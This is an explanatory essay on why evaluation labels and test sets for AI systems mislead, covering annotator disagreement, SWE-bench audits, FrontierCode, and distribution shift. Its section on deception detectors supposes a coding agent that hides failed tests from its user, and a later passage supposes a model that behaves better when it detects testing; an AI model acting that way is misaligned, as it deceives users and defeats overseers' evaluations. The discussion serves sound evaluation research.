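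Some changes to a task raise both agreement and accuracy. Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger report a 2023 study in which people assessed students' short reading-comprehension answers. When they chose the better of two answers instead of putting each answer in a category, agreement (alpha) rose from 0.66 to 0.80 and accuracy increased by 13%. The accuracy gain makes the result persuasive, because alpha might have risen just as much if the assessors had simply started to prefer longer answers.

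### Why annotators disagree

A team needs to know what causes disagreement before trying to reduce it. The table adapts a classification by Harvey and colleagues to the chatbot.

| Cause | Example | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A tired annotator misses a line about chest pain | The same person gives a different label the second time | Feedback, retraining or shorter shifts, then relabelling |
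| Unclear instructions | The guidelines don't mention people who have run out of insulin | People are consistent with themselves but split over one type of message | Settle the point, rewrite the rule and relabel the affected messages |
| Missing information | A message reads only "it's happening again" | Annotators choose "cannot tell" when they have the option | Add the sender's history, or keep "cannot tell" as the label |
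| Different judgements | Annotators rate whether the chatbot's reply was kind | The split remains after the instructions are clear | Keep each person's label, or openly choose one standard |

Harvey and colleagues add a fifth source, annotators unsuited to the task, such as a language model answering questions meant to reveal human preferences.

The wrong response to low agreement can do harm. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study of managers who treated low agreement as proof of bad work, rejected large numbers of annotators' submissions and declined to pay for them. If unclear instructions caused the disagreement, the next group of annotators would have disagreed just as much.

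The simplest way to identify carelessness is to have people label some of the same items again later, without seeing their earlier answers. This measures test-retest reliability. Someone who contradicts their own earlier labels is probably making random errors, while two people who each repeat their own labels but differ from each other probably understand the task differently. Very few teams do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-processing research, and one of their interviewees said, "I don't know that that's ever been done." There is no accepted rule for how long to wait, and people may remember their first answers if the gap is short.

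Language models used as judges need the same check. Haldar and Hockenmaier found in *Rating Roulette* that LLM judges scored the same texts inconsistently from one run to the next, and in the worst case the scores were almost arbitrary. If two such judges give a text different scores, it would be a mistake to treat the scores as two points of view before measuring how much each judge's own scores vary between runs.

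When information is missing, Harvey and colleagues suggest either reprocessing the data or filtering out the affected items. Filtering seems reasonable for training data, but in a test set it has the same effect as dropping disputed messages. People will keep sending "it's happening again", and the company needs to know how its chatbot responds. The best reply may be a question, but with only the labels "urgent" and "not urgent", there is no way to mark that reply as correct.

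### Items with several defensible labels

Unlike urgency, many things that annotators label have no single right answer. Plank gives the example of someone who, when asked whether everything is OK, replies that they are just mad at their agent. Annotators who must label the reply yes or no could defend either answer.

Plank calls such differences "human label variation" and separates them from errors such as slips of attention. Plank considers "disagreement" a misleading word for them because it implies that the two labels can't both be right. One study Plank cites, on how people judge whether one sentence follows from another, found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data.

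Baden and colleagues describe three ways a text can support more than one label. It may contain too few clues to its meaning, it may have several meanings at once, or its meaning may be clear but fit more than one category. The third is a fault in the categories, and a team can often fix it by letting annotators choose more than one.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what goes wrong when a team ignores this variation and chooses an LLM judge by its agreement with people. It compares forced-choice ratings, where the rater picks one option, with response-set ratings, where the rater picks every option that could reasonably apply. With a response set, a rater can label a comment toxic, not toxic or both.

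Forcing raters to choose one label hides whether they would also have accepted another. Suppose 60% of raters call a comment toxic and 40% call it not toxic. Each rater may have thought only one answer was reasonable, or all of them may have thought both were, with 60% leaning towards "toxic". The share who would accept "toxic" as a reasonable label could therefore be anything from 60% to 100%. A website that wants to hide every comment that could reasonably count as toxic needs to know that share.

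Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the response sets from forced choices alone unless the task tells raters what to do when several options seem right. They suggest adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. This is close to the option that teams remove to raise agreement, except that it comes with a rule for when to use it.

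They then tested eight commercial LLMs as judges on 11 rating tasks for properties such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Each model rated each item ten times in both formats. The models differed widely in how they handled doubtful cases. In the task of rating whether summaries were fluent, the estimated chance that a model would also accept the positive label after choosing the negative one ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models.

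Guerdan and colleagues ranked the judges by their agreement with people's forced choices, and again by how well they would do a practical job, such as deciding which comments to filter out. On the toxicity task, Claude Sonnet 3.5 came first of eight by forced-choice agreement and Mistral Small came seventh. When the comparison used response sets, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. In the conference version of the paper, which uses nine judges, the largest such loss was 31%. The choice of method didn't always matter. On one of the sentence-pair tasks, for example, the same judge came first in both rankings.

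The human response sets in this experiment are partly hypothetical. The datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues assumed various probabilities, within the range they had estimated for the models, that a person who chose one label would also have accepted the other. A team could therefore lose 30%, but the loss in a real project would depend on how people handle doubtful cases. If people rarely see more than one reasonable answer, the best measures based on forced choices do nearly as well as response sets, but choosing by simple counts of matching labels still leads to worse judges.

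A team that already has forced-choice labels doesn't have to start again. In the same experiments, collecting both kinds of rating for just 100 items was enough to correct most of the problem.

### Does agreement have to come first?

Content analysts have traditionally required data to show agreement before anyone uses it. Hayes and Krippendorff write that conclusions from such data "can be trusted only after demonstrating their reliability". If other people following the same instructions would have produced different labels, the labels depend on who did the labeling. In the extreme case, where alpha is 0, the labels have no statistical relationship to the items and can't validly measure anything about them.

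In *Intercoder Agreement with ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff adds a practical reason to test agreement early: "reliability cannot be observed before running into trouble". Krippendorff doesn't claim that agreement is enough, and Baden and colleagues quote an earlier statement that reliability "is only a prerequisite to validity".

Plank objects to requiring every dataset to meet an agreement threshold, as do Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger. Plank argues that when a team reduces several people's answers to one, it discards information about how people understand the item, then trains and tests software as if only one answer were acceptable. Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger argue that high agreement can hide shallow labels and encourage teams to settle on an answer too early. They want other evidence alongside agreement, such as whether the labels predict how much students learn.

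A strict agreement threshold can also favour questions that are easy to agree on over questions that matter. Annotators will nearly always agree on whether a tutor used a student's name. They will agree much less on how well the tutor supported the student's thinking, yet *Modernizing Ground Truth* notes that such ratings are often more closely related to what students later learn. A team that required a kappa of 0.8 for every label might keep the first and discard the second.

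Much of this dispute depends on whether each item has one right answer. When it does, Krippendorff's side is right to treat low agreement as a warning, because every disagreement means that someone has made a mistake. In the expert-review project that Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger describe, crowd workers reached a kappa of only 0.074, barely better than chance, so it would make little sense to trust any one worker's labels. But a minimum kappa of 0.8 would also have excluded the experts' independent labels, which reached 0.486 and were probably worth having.

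When several labels are defensible, two annotators can differ without either being wrong. Plank and others who share this view are right that a low agreement score doesn't prove the data is bad in such cases. But a team could use the same argument to excuse careless work, and Plank accepts that the problem of separating errors from real variation is still unsolved.

Baden and colleagues count disagreement as valid only if it is replicable. Suppose 50 people label a text and split 60% to 40%. If another 50 split in about the same way, the division is a stable fact about how people read the text. If the second group splits 20% to 80%, the first result was mostly noise or depended on who was in the group. This is still a test of reliability, but it applies to the spread of answers instead of a single label. Krippendorff's principle therefore still holds, although the usual agreement check, which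 requires one label per item, no longer fits. The two sides may disagree less than they appear to, since *Measuring the Reliability of Qualitative Text Analysis Data* (2004) had already extended alpha to texts with multiple interpretations.

Many of the worst practices also break the rules of people who prioritise agreement. Hayes and Krippendorff require that annotators work independently and that agreement be measured on a random, or nearly random, sample of the data. A team breaks the sampling rule if it deletes disputed items before calculating alpha, and the independence rule if it discusses its labels until kappa reaches 0.80, a practice that *Modernizing Ground Truth* criticises.

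The chatbot company can satisfy both sides by calculating agreement on all 1,000 messages before anyone discusses or deletes any of them. It can then use the disputed messages to find gaps in its guidelines. It can also keep each person's original label, as Plank recommends. The 150 disputed messages should stay in the test, with their own error rate. If that rate is 30%, compared with 4% for the other messages, a manager can see that the software shouldn't handle the disputed kind alone.

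## Labels that answer a different question from the real task

Annotators can follow their instructions perfectly and still produce labels that don't suit the real task. Suppose a chatbot company's staff label whether patients' messages sound urgent. They can label every message correctly without identifying who needs care, because they see only the text, while the nurse who assigns appointments can also open the sender's medical record.

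Suppose 100 messages say only that the sender feels dizzy, and 10 of the senders need care that day because of something in their medical record. From the text alone, the best label for every message is "not urgent", which is right 90% of the time. Careful staff who see only the text will therefore agree on all 100 labels, but 10 of the labels will be wrong.

Such labels also penalise better software. Compare a program that reads only the text with one that also reads the records:

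| | Text only | Text and records |
|---|---|---|
| Marked urgent, of the 10 who need care | 0 | 8 |
| Marked urgent, of the 90 who don't | 0 | 2 |
| Errors according to the staff's labels | 0 | 10 |
| True errors | 10 | 4 |

The second program makes fewer than half as many mistakes, but the test gives the first one a perfect score.

Labels can also be wrong for the task when a team records something convenient instead of the outcome it cares about. The company might count a message as urgent if the sender phoned the clinic within a day. Phone logs are exact, but some healthy people will phone and some very ill people won't.

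### Radiologists who could not see earlier images

In 2019 the radiology department of a large American hospital was choosing AI tools to help read scans. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf followed the department's managers, who were radiologists, through 11 months of meetings and trials for *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021). Five tools looked promising on paper.

Most of the published scores were AUCs. An AUC is the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The reference labels determine which cases count as diseased or healthy. The brain tool's scores came from a similar measure suited to outlines.

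| Tool | Published score | Source of the labels | After the hospital's trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines brain tumours | 0.79 to 0.91 | One of four experts, then a neuroradiologist's corrections | Went forward |
| Estimates bone age from a child's hand X-ray | 0.989 | Average of three radiologists | Went forward |
| Finds cancer on mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsies | Unclear |
| Classifies breast lesions on ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsies, or a physician's diagnosis a year later | Unclear |
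| Moves urgent chest X-rays up the queue | 0.85 to 0.97 | Four radiologists | Went forward |

The hospital then tried all five tools on its own cases, and its radiologists supplied most of the labels. Every tool disappointed the managers. One manager complained that the brain tool's outline included half the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour.

To find out why, the managers compared how people had made the labels with how radiologists work. They learned that the human readers in the mammogram study had not looked at patients' earlier mammograms. Radiologists always consult these, and Lebovitz and colleagues write that the profession regards skipping them as malpractice. The developers had withheld the images so that people and software would work from the same material. One manager called this "not even close to real practice".

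Withholding the other images is reasonable when the aim is to compare a person fairly with a program that sees only one image. But the person who writes the reference labels should use everything that helps establish the truth, even if the software won't have it.

It is unclear which of these roles the readers had. Lebovitz and colleagues describe them as the people who produced the labels, but their summary of the tool lists biopsy results as its labels. If the summary is right, the labels were fairly sound, and the missing images would then have put the radiologists whose score the tool beat by 0.11 at a disadvantage.

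The hospital's trials had weaknesses too. For most breast cases, the label was a single radiologist's opinion, so the mammogram tool may have been scored against less accurate labels in the trial than in the published study. Only the hospital that developed the bone-age tool had tested it before, and radiologists elsewhere may have learned a different standard. A poor result could therefore be due to the tool, unfamiliar patients or the hospital's own labels. The managers came to recognise this. "The standard we use is the radiologists' read," one said, "but is the radiologist right? We don't know!"

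Three of the tools went forward anyway, because the managers considered what each one was for. The chest tool only changes the order in which radiologists read scans, so a false alarm does little harm. The managers relabelled an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal" because they didn't want it to push patients up the queue. One manager thought the current way of measuring brain tumours was so bad that almost anything would improve on it.

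The chatbot company could check for missing context with little effort by having staff relabel 100 messages with the senders' records open and count how many labels change. This would catch the messages from dizzy patients, but not cases where the records also lack the missing context.

### Health costs in place of illness

Because hospital bills are exact, two clerks who add up what a patient cost last year will get the same total. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed that this total can be badly misleading. American hospitals were choosing patients for programmes that give extra help to people with serious health needs, using software that ranked patients by their predicted costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

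Sicker patients often cost more, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The software's risk score was a prediction of cost, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Removing that disparity would have raised the Black share of patients chosen for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so testing it against its own labels would not have revealed the problem.

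### Passing tests in place of good code

Developers of AI coding tools also have a convenient stand-in for the real task. In SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, a model gets a problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and has to fix the code. The fix counts as correct if it passes a set of automated tests that the model can't see. These tests come from a human programmer's original fix. Some fail on the old code and pass once the problem is solved, while others check that everything else still works.

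Running the tests twice on the same code nearly always gives the same result, so their reliability is close to perfect. But the programmer wrote the tests to check one particular fix, and another fix that is just as good may fail them.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for flaws. Three developers rated each task on whether the problem description left out too much and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a severe rating, which is much stricter than a majority vote. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI released 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

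The research group Epoch AI estimated that only 5% to 10% of the dataset's tasks were faulty, reasoning that the projects' own maintainers had accepted every underlying fix and three annotators had assessed every task.

OpenAI then checked again. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published that February, the company took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

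- In 49, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One task could be passed only by creating a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description.
- In 26, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other 7 had assorted problems.

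Those 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, and that share is higher if any of the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit are also flawed. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

The first screening probably failed because it asked people to imagine solutions they hadn't seen. To notice that a test is too strict, a developer has to think of a valid fix that would fail it, and three developers who can't think of one will all approve the task. The developers may not have known the project's code well, either. The auditors had a clue the first group lacked, because they started from tasks that a strong model kept failing.

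A few of the nearly impossible tasks also measured memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, the tests required a new parameter that the description didn't explicitly mention, and the model's written reasoning cited the software version that introduced it. Every model OpenAI checked could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks, so each had evidently seen part of the benchmark in training. Such a model can pass a task with a faulty test by remembering the answer, even when a better programmer who had never seen the task would fail.

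OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents that could run the code then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249 broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

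Some of these faults were tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. This was the fault that human reviewers chose most often for 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-led review. The audit of SWE-bench Verified could hardly have found such tests, because it began with tasks that a model had failed.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail. This would include the results of any audit, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. The second score seems especially useful because it would show whether the faulty tasks affect the ranking or only lower everyone's score.

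### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

Even a fair test leaves out much of what matters to a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to merge into the shared code. They also care whether a change is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves unrelated code alone. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which models with high benchmark scores often wrote changes that maintainers wouldn't accept.

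In the March 2026 experiment, four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by AI. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They decided whether to accept it or ask for revisions, much as they would in their normal work.

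The researchers also mixed in 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Some rejections may reflect the artificial setting, since the code was old and the maintainers lacked the automated checks they normally run. Others were close calls, as the maintainers rated about 85% of the 47 changes at least 80% of the way to acceptable.

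Because maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, they would still turn down about a third of a model's changes if those were exactly as good. The researchers therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Suppose a model passes the automated tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers would accept its work on 24%, a raw gap of 36 points. The adjustment raises the acceptance rate to 24 / 0.68 = 35% and shrinks the gap to 25 points. The test score needs no adjustment because all the original human changes pass the tests.

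Across the five models, the adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24.2 points below the automated score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even allowing for noise in their decisions, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Poor code quality was one reason, but some changes broke other code and some didn't fix the problem.

The adjusted figure is less exact than it looks. The 68% comes from a sample of 47, so it is uncertain by about 13 points either way, and the published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. A rough calculation puts the average gap anywhere between about 16 and 30 points. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers reject acceptable changes from people and from models equally often, but the gap is too large for these uncertainties to account for it.

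Each model got one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review, so the researchers also don't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Better prompting might have fixed many of the problems. The researchers don't say that the benchmark is useless for comparing models, either. They found some sign that the gap was growing over time, but they couldn't distinguish it from noise when they looked only at models that had been the best available when they were released. All five models are now at least a year old, so the 24 points can't be subtracted from a current model's score.

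Maintainers turned down about a third of the human-written changes that projects had already merged, so a team that chose its labels by consistency alone would still pick the automated tests over the maintainers' judgments.

The tests on this benchmark err in both directions. The OpenAI audit found tests that reject correct code, which makes models look worse than they are, but maintainers also rejected code that had passed, so the score can make models look better than they are. Fixing only the tests that reject correct code would raise scores and could widen the gap between the benchmark and real use.

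### FrontierCode

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI coding company Cognition, grades code changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote its tasks and grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. A change scores zero if it fails any "blocker", a criterion that a maintainer would require it to meet before merging. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the criteria it meets, weighted by importance.

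In one task, the model had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it everywhere. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines the old way. The output was identical, so the code would have passed a test of behaviour. But if someone later changed where warnings go, only the first line would move, a problem the maintainer had made a blocker.

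Lu and colleagues also describe a good way to find bad criteria. Each task's author tries to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, then writes a valid solution as different as possible from the original and checks whether it fails. This replaces the guesswork in the 2024 screening with actual attempts. An AI agent also looks for further loopholes.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on October 27, draws on 55% more projects than the previous version and has 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on requirements that a good programmer would infer, such as fixing the same bug in a second place that the request doesn't mention. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at launch, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Grok 4.7 at 28.6%. These three were much closer together on the previous version, at 54.6%, 53.3% and 47.6%.

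These scores still don't come from live merge decisions. The maintainers write the criteria in advance, and automated tests and a language model apply them. That makes grading repeatable, but a label gap can still arise wherever a maintainer forgot something or the language model misjudges the code. Lu and colleagues write that maintainers would approve any change that meets the criteria. That seems too confident, given that four maintainers turned down a third of the human changes that others had merged.

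The published evidence on accuracy is also hard to interpret. Lu and colleagues say in one place that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, meaning that it passes fewer bad solutions. Elsewhere they say it makes 81% fewer classification errors than other leading benchmarks, which is a different measure because it would also count good solutions marked as failures. Outsiders can't easily check either claim, because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models won't train on them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels version 1.1 "Not enough info".

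FrontierCode is probably a better guide to useful code than tests alone, since its criteria cover more of what maintainers look at. But a decision to merge is a stand-in for whether code will work and stay easy to maintain. Because Cognition found problems in the changes that projects had merged, its reference solution differs from the merged version in 80% of tasks. In one case, an AI agent found a security hole in the merged code.

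### When nobody can observe the true state

A team can sometimes replace annotators' opinions with later evidence. For example, a biopsy can show whether a lesion was cancer, and a follow-up call can show whether a patient needed care. No such evidence is available yet for deception by AI models.

Researchers want software that detects when a model is deceiving its users, perhaps by examining the model's internal activity. To measure how well a detector works, they need examples that they can confidently label deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks such examples. Deception, in their sense, requires that the model be trying to make someone believe something false, so a false statement alone isn't enough to justify the label. Nobody can directly observe what a model believes or intends.

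Suppose an AI coding agent reports that all its tests passed, but the log shows that two failed. The agent may have misread the log, written a cheerful ending because most reports in its training data end that way, or noticed the failures and hidden them so that the user would accept the work. Only the last is deception in the strict sense. Three annotators who read the report and the log could all label the report "deceptive", but they would only have agreed that it was false.

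Researchers can avoid some of this doubt by telling a model to lie. The label then seems certain, because they know the model was following an instruction. But they are using obedience to that instruction as a stand-in for deception, and a model that lies on request, or plays a liar in a game, may work quite differently inside from one that misleads a user for its own ends. A detector could score perfectly on such examples by recognising the instruction or the game, and still miss the cases that people worry about.

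If the agent writes in its reasoning that it will hide the failures so the user won't notice, "deceptive" becomes a much safer label. But the reasoning may be incomplete, so the lack of any mention of the failures wouldn't prove that the agent was honest. Labelling only the cases with a written plan to deceive would also leave out models that deceive without writing one down, and a detector would be most useful for those cases.

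Experiments can rule out some innocent explanations. Researchers might run the same task many times and tell the agent in half the runs that someone will check the log. If the false reports nearly vanish in those runs, misreading becomes a less likely cause. But the warning might just make the agent read more carefully, so researchers should also show that it can read the log correctly without one. Each of these tests makes the label more credible but not certain. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda likewise find the workarounds they consider valuable but not enough on their own.

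Until there is a better method, a team can label what it can check. Anyone with the log can verify the label "the report contradicts the log", and a detector that finds such reports would be useful. Its score should be reported under that same label. A detector that catches 95% of false reports has not been shown to catch 95% of deception, and renaming the dataset column "deceptive" would hide the difference.

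## Test cases and conditions that differ from deployment

Suppose the chatbot company has traced all 400 senders, found out who needed care that day and corrected every wrong label. Measured against the corrected labels, its software gets 6% of the messages wrong. If the company could label every future message just as well, the label gap would be zero. But patients could still see a much higher error rate, because the population gap remains. The 400 messages may differ from the ones patients send, and patients may use the chatbot in ways the test didn't include.

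### Three ways a population can change

A population of cases can be described by how often each combination of input and correct label occurs. If x is a message and y is whether its sender needs care that day, there are two ways to break this down:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y given x) = P(y) × P(x given y)

A test set can differ from deployment in how often each message occurs, P(x), or in the chance that someone who sends that message needs care, P(y given x). It can also differ in the shares of senders who do and don't need care, P(y), or in the messages that each of those groups writes, P(x given y).

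| What changes | Common name | What stays the same | Chatbot example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs, P(x) | Covariate shift | P(y given x) | People typed the test messages on a website, but most patients dictate theirs to a phone |
| The class frequencies, P(y) | Label shift | P(x given y) | Half the test messages are urgent, but only 1% of real ones are |
| The relation between input and correct label, P(y given x) | Concept drift | P(x) | "Fever and a rash" can usually wait, but not once measles is spreading in the town |

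A real measles outbreak would bring all three changes together, since more people would write about rashes, more of them would need care, and the same words would be a stronger sign of danger. Telling the changes apart still helps because they need different fixes. If only the class frequencies differ, the company can correct its figures with arithmetic. If the inputs differ, it probably needs new messages. If the relation between messages and labels has changed, it has to relabel messages it already has, even though every old label was correct at the time.

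A change in the mix of inputs can raise the error rate even if the software handles each kind of message as well as before. Suppose it gets 5% of long messages wrong and 15% of short ones. If 10% of the test messages are short, the test error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 15% = 6%. If 60% of real messages are short, the real error rate is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 15% = 11%.

The 6% average also hides how much worse the service is for people who write short messages. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) calls this "distributional concealment" and lists it among three recurring reasons why AI tools with good test scores are less useful in practice.

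In an early handwriting-recognition competition that NIST ran decades ago, census workers wrote the training examples, but high-school students wrote the official test. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, recount that systems with less than 1% error on the census workers' writing did substantially worse on the students'. The problem was the change in handwriting, since the labels meant the same thing in both sets.

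The computer scientist Yann LeCun later rearranged the data to make MNIST, which became a standard dataset. LeCun included writers from both groups in the training set and in the test set, but no individual writer appeared in both sets. This made the test fair for software trained on those two groups, but it couldn't show how well the software would read the handwriting of other groups, such as doctors.

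### When urgent messages are rare

Many teams fill half of a test set with the rarer class because they would otherwise have too few examples to study. This is reasonable, but it changes what some scores mean.

Sensitivity is the share of urgent messages that the software marks urgent. Specificity is the share of non-urgent messages that it marks not urgent. Precision is the share of messages marked urgent that really are urgent, so it tells a nurse how far to trust an alert. Precision depends on prevalence as well as on the software:

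precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The numerator is the share of all messages that are correct alerts, and the denominator adds the false alarms. Take a program with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and give it 10,000 messages:

| | Half are urgent | 1% are urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages | 5,000 | 100 |
| Urgent messages found | 4,750 | 95 |
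| Urgent messages missed | 250 | 5 |
| False alarms | 250 | 495 |
| Precision | 4,750 / 5,000 = 95% | 95 / 590 = 16% |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 95% |

The program recognises both kinds of message equally well in the two columns. Precision falls in the right-hand column because non-urgent messages outnumber urgent ones by 99 to 1, so even a 5% error rate on them produces far more false alarms than there are urgent messages. About five of every six alerts are false, and a nurse who checks them all day may start to ignore them.

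Overall accuracy does not show this, because it is 95% in both columns. At 1% prevalence, a program that never marked anything urgent would be 99% accurate.

The same change makes a "not urgent" label more reliable. When half the messages are urgent, 5% of those marked "not urgent" come from people who need care. When 1% are urgent, only 5 out of 9,410 do, or about 0.05%.

Whether the program is good enough therefore depends on what the company does with its results. If nurses read all 10,000 messages, reading the 590 alerts first would get most of the urgent patients seen sooner. If the company sent an ambulance for every alert, the program would be useless. At the same sensitivity, the program would need a specificity of about 99% for even half its alerts to be correct, and about 99.95% to get back to 95% precision. A test with only 200 non-urgent messages could hardly distinguish those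 two specificities.

The formula lets a team adjust its precision estimate for a new prevalence without collecting more data, but only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which is a strong assumption. When staff search for 200 urgent messages, they may find the obvious ones, such as those reporting crushing chest pain, and overlook messages from people who write that they just feel odd. The software's sensitivity would then be lower in real use than in the test.

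Mondal and Bhardwaj cite a widely used program from the health-records company Epic that warns hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program did well in internal validation but later missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. A lower rate of sepsis could have reduced its precision, but couldn't by itself have made it miss a larger share of cases.

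### Where benchmark questions come from

Test cases often differ from real ones because the team never drew them from real use. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from papers at leading conferences up to 2024. They found that 12.3% relied entirely on convenience samples, which are cases chosen because they are easy to get, such as questions from an existing dataset.

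The share of benchmarks that used convenience samples at all is less clear. Bean and colleagues write in one place that another 27.0% used them in part, which would bring the total to 39.3%, but in another place they give 27.0% as the total.

Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling, which means defining the full range of cases and drawing from it by chance, and 7.0% used only random sampling. Teams more often chose cases deliberately to cover certain topics, or took those that met set rules. Both methods can give good coverage, but the resulting mix may not match how often each kind of case occurs in real use.

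Bean and colleagues give the example of benchmarks that reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. The exam's writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so even if every answer in the key is right, a model's score doesn't show how well it would handle awkward numbers, such as those in a company's accounts.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query from someone's request in plain English. About 41% used at least some artificial tasks, such as answering questions about characters in an invented conversation. About 43% reused material from earlier benchmarks, so any gaps in one dataset could easily carry over to the next. Only 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting.

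A convenience sample is sometimes appropriate. AIME questions are the right test of whether a model would pass AIME, but problems arise when a team treats the score as evidence about other work.

The percentages also depend on the reviewers' judgement. Two experts separately reviewed each of 46 papers, and their chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.524. The broad pattern is probably right, but the decimal places don't mean much.

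### Safety benchmarks and ordinary conversations

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared the prompts in two well-known safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. AdvBench contains 520 prompts and HarmBench 400, all meant to draw harmful answers from a model.

Kaur measured similarity in two ways. One method counts the words two texts share, giving more weight to unusual ones, and the other uses a small language model to compare the texts' meanings. On the first measure, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. On the second, the figures were 0.19 and 0.055.

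Some of this difference is expected, because the benchmark prompts all ask for harmful things while ordinary chats cover all kinds of subjects. On two further measures, the two benchmarks differed from each other about as much as they did from the real queries, and Kaur concludes that even together they don't represent what users send.

Kaur also argues that a low harm rate in testing sets no upper limit on the harm rate in deployment unless the team assumes something that links the two. This argument doesn't depend on how anyone measures similarity. If a model gives no harmful answers to a large sample of test prompts, its harm rate on prompts of that kind is probably low. But all the harm could come from a kind of prompt that is extremely rare in the test and makes up almost all of real use.

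For example, the health chatbot might give safe advice in English but mix up drug doses in Spanish. It could answer 10,000 English test messages without causing harm, then give dangerous advice every day at a clinic where nearly everyone writes in Spanish. Testing it on another 10,000 English messages would only make the company more confident in a harm rate that doesn't apply to that clinic.

One possible linking assumption is that no kind of message is more than ten times as common in deployment as in the test, and that the model treats each kind the same way in both. Each kind then adds at most ten times as much to the harm rate in deployment as it does in the test, so the overall rate is at most ten times as high. Kaur calculates from zero harmful answers to 520 prompts that the harm rate on such prompts is below 0.57%, with 95% confidence. Under this assumption, the deployment rate would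 be below 5.7%.

That is a real limit, but it depends on two claims that the test can't establish. The first is that the test included every kind of message patients send, which is false if it left out even one, as it did with the Spanish messages. The second is that the model behaves the same way in deployment as in the test, which is false if it detects that it is being tested and behaves better.

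Kaur acknowledges an important limitation of the comparison. LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly contains ordinary chats, which don't represent real attacks. A benchmark of attacks should look different from everyday conversation, and AdvBench and HarmBench could be very close to what real attackers write. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so outsiders can't check whether they are. Kaur thinks building one matters more than enlarging the current benchmarks.

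A good score on these benchmarks therefore doesn't measure a model's harm rate in everyday chats. It is still unclear how well the score predicts the model's behaviour under attack.

### Models alone and people using them

A test can use the right cases and still leave out the people who will use the system. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) measured how much this matters in a randomised study from Oxford with 1,298 adults in the UK.

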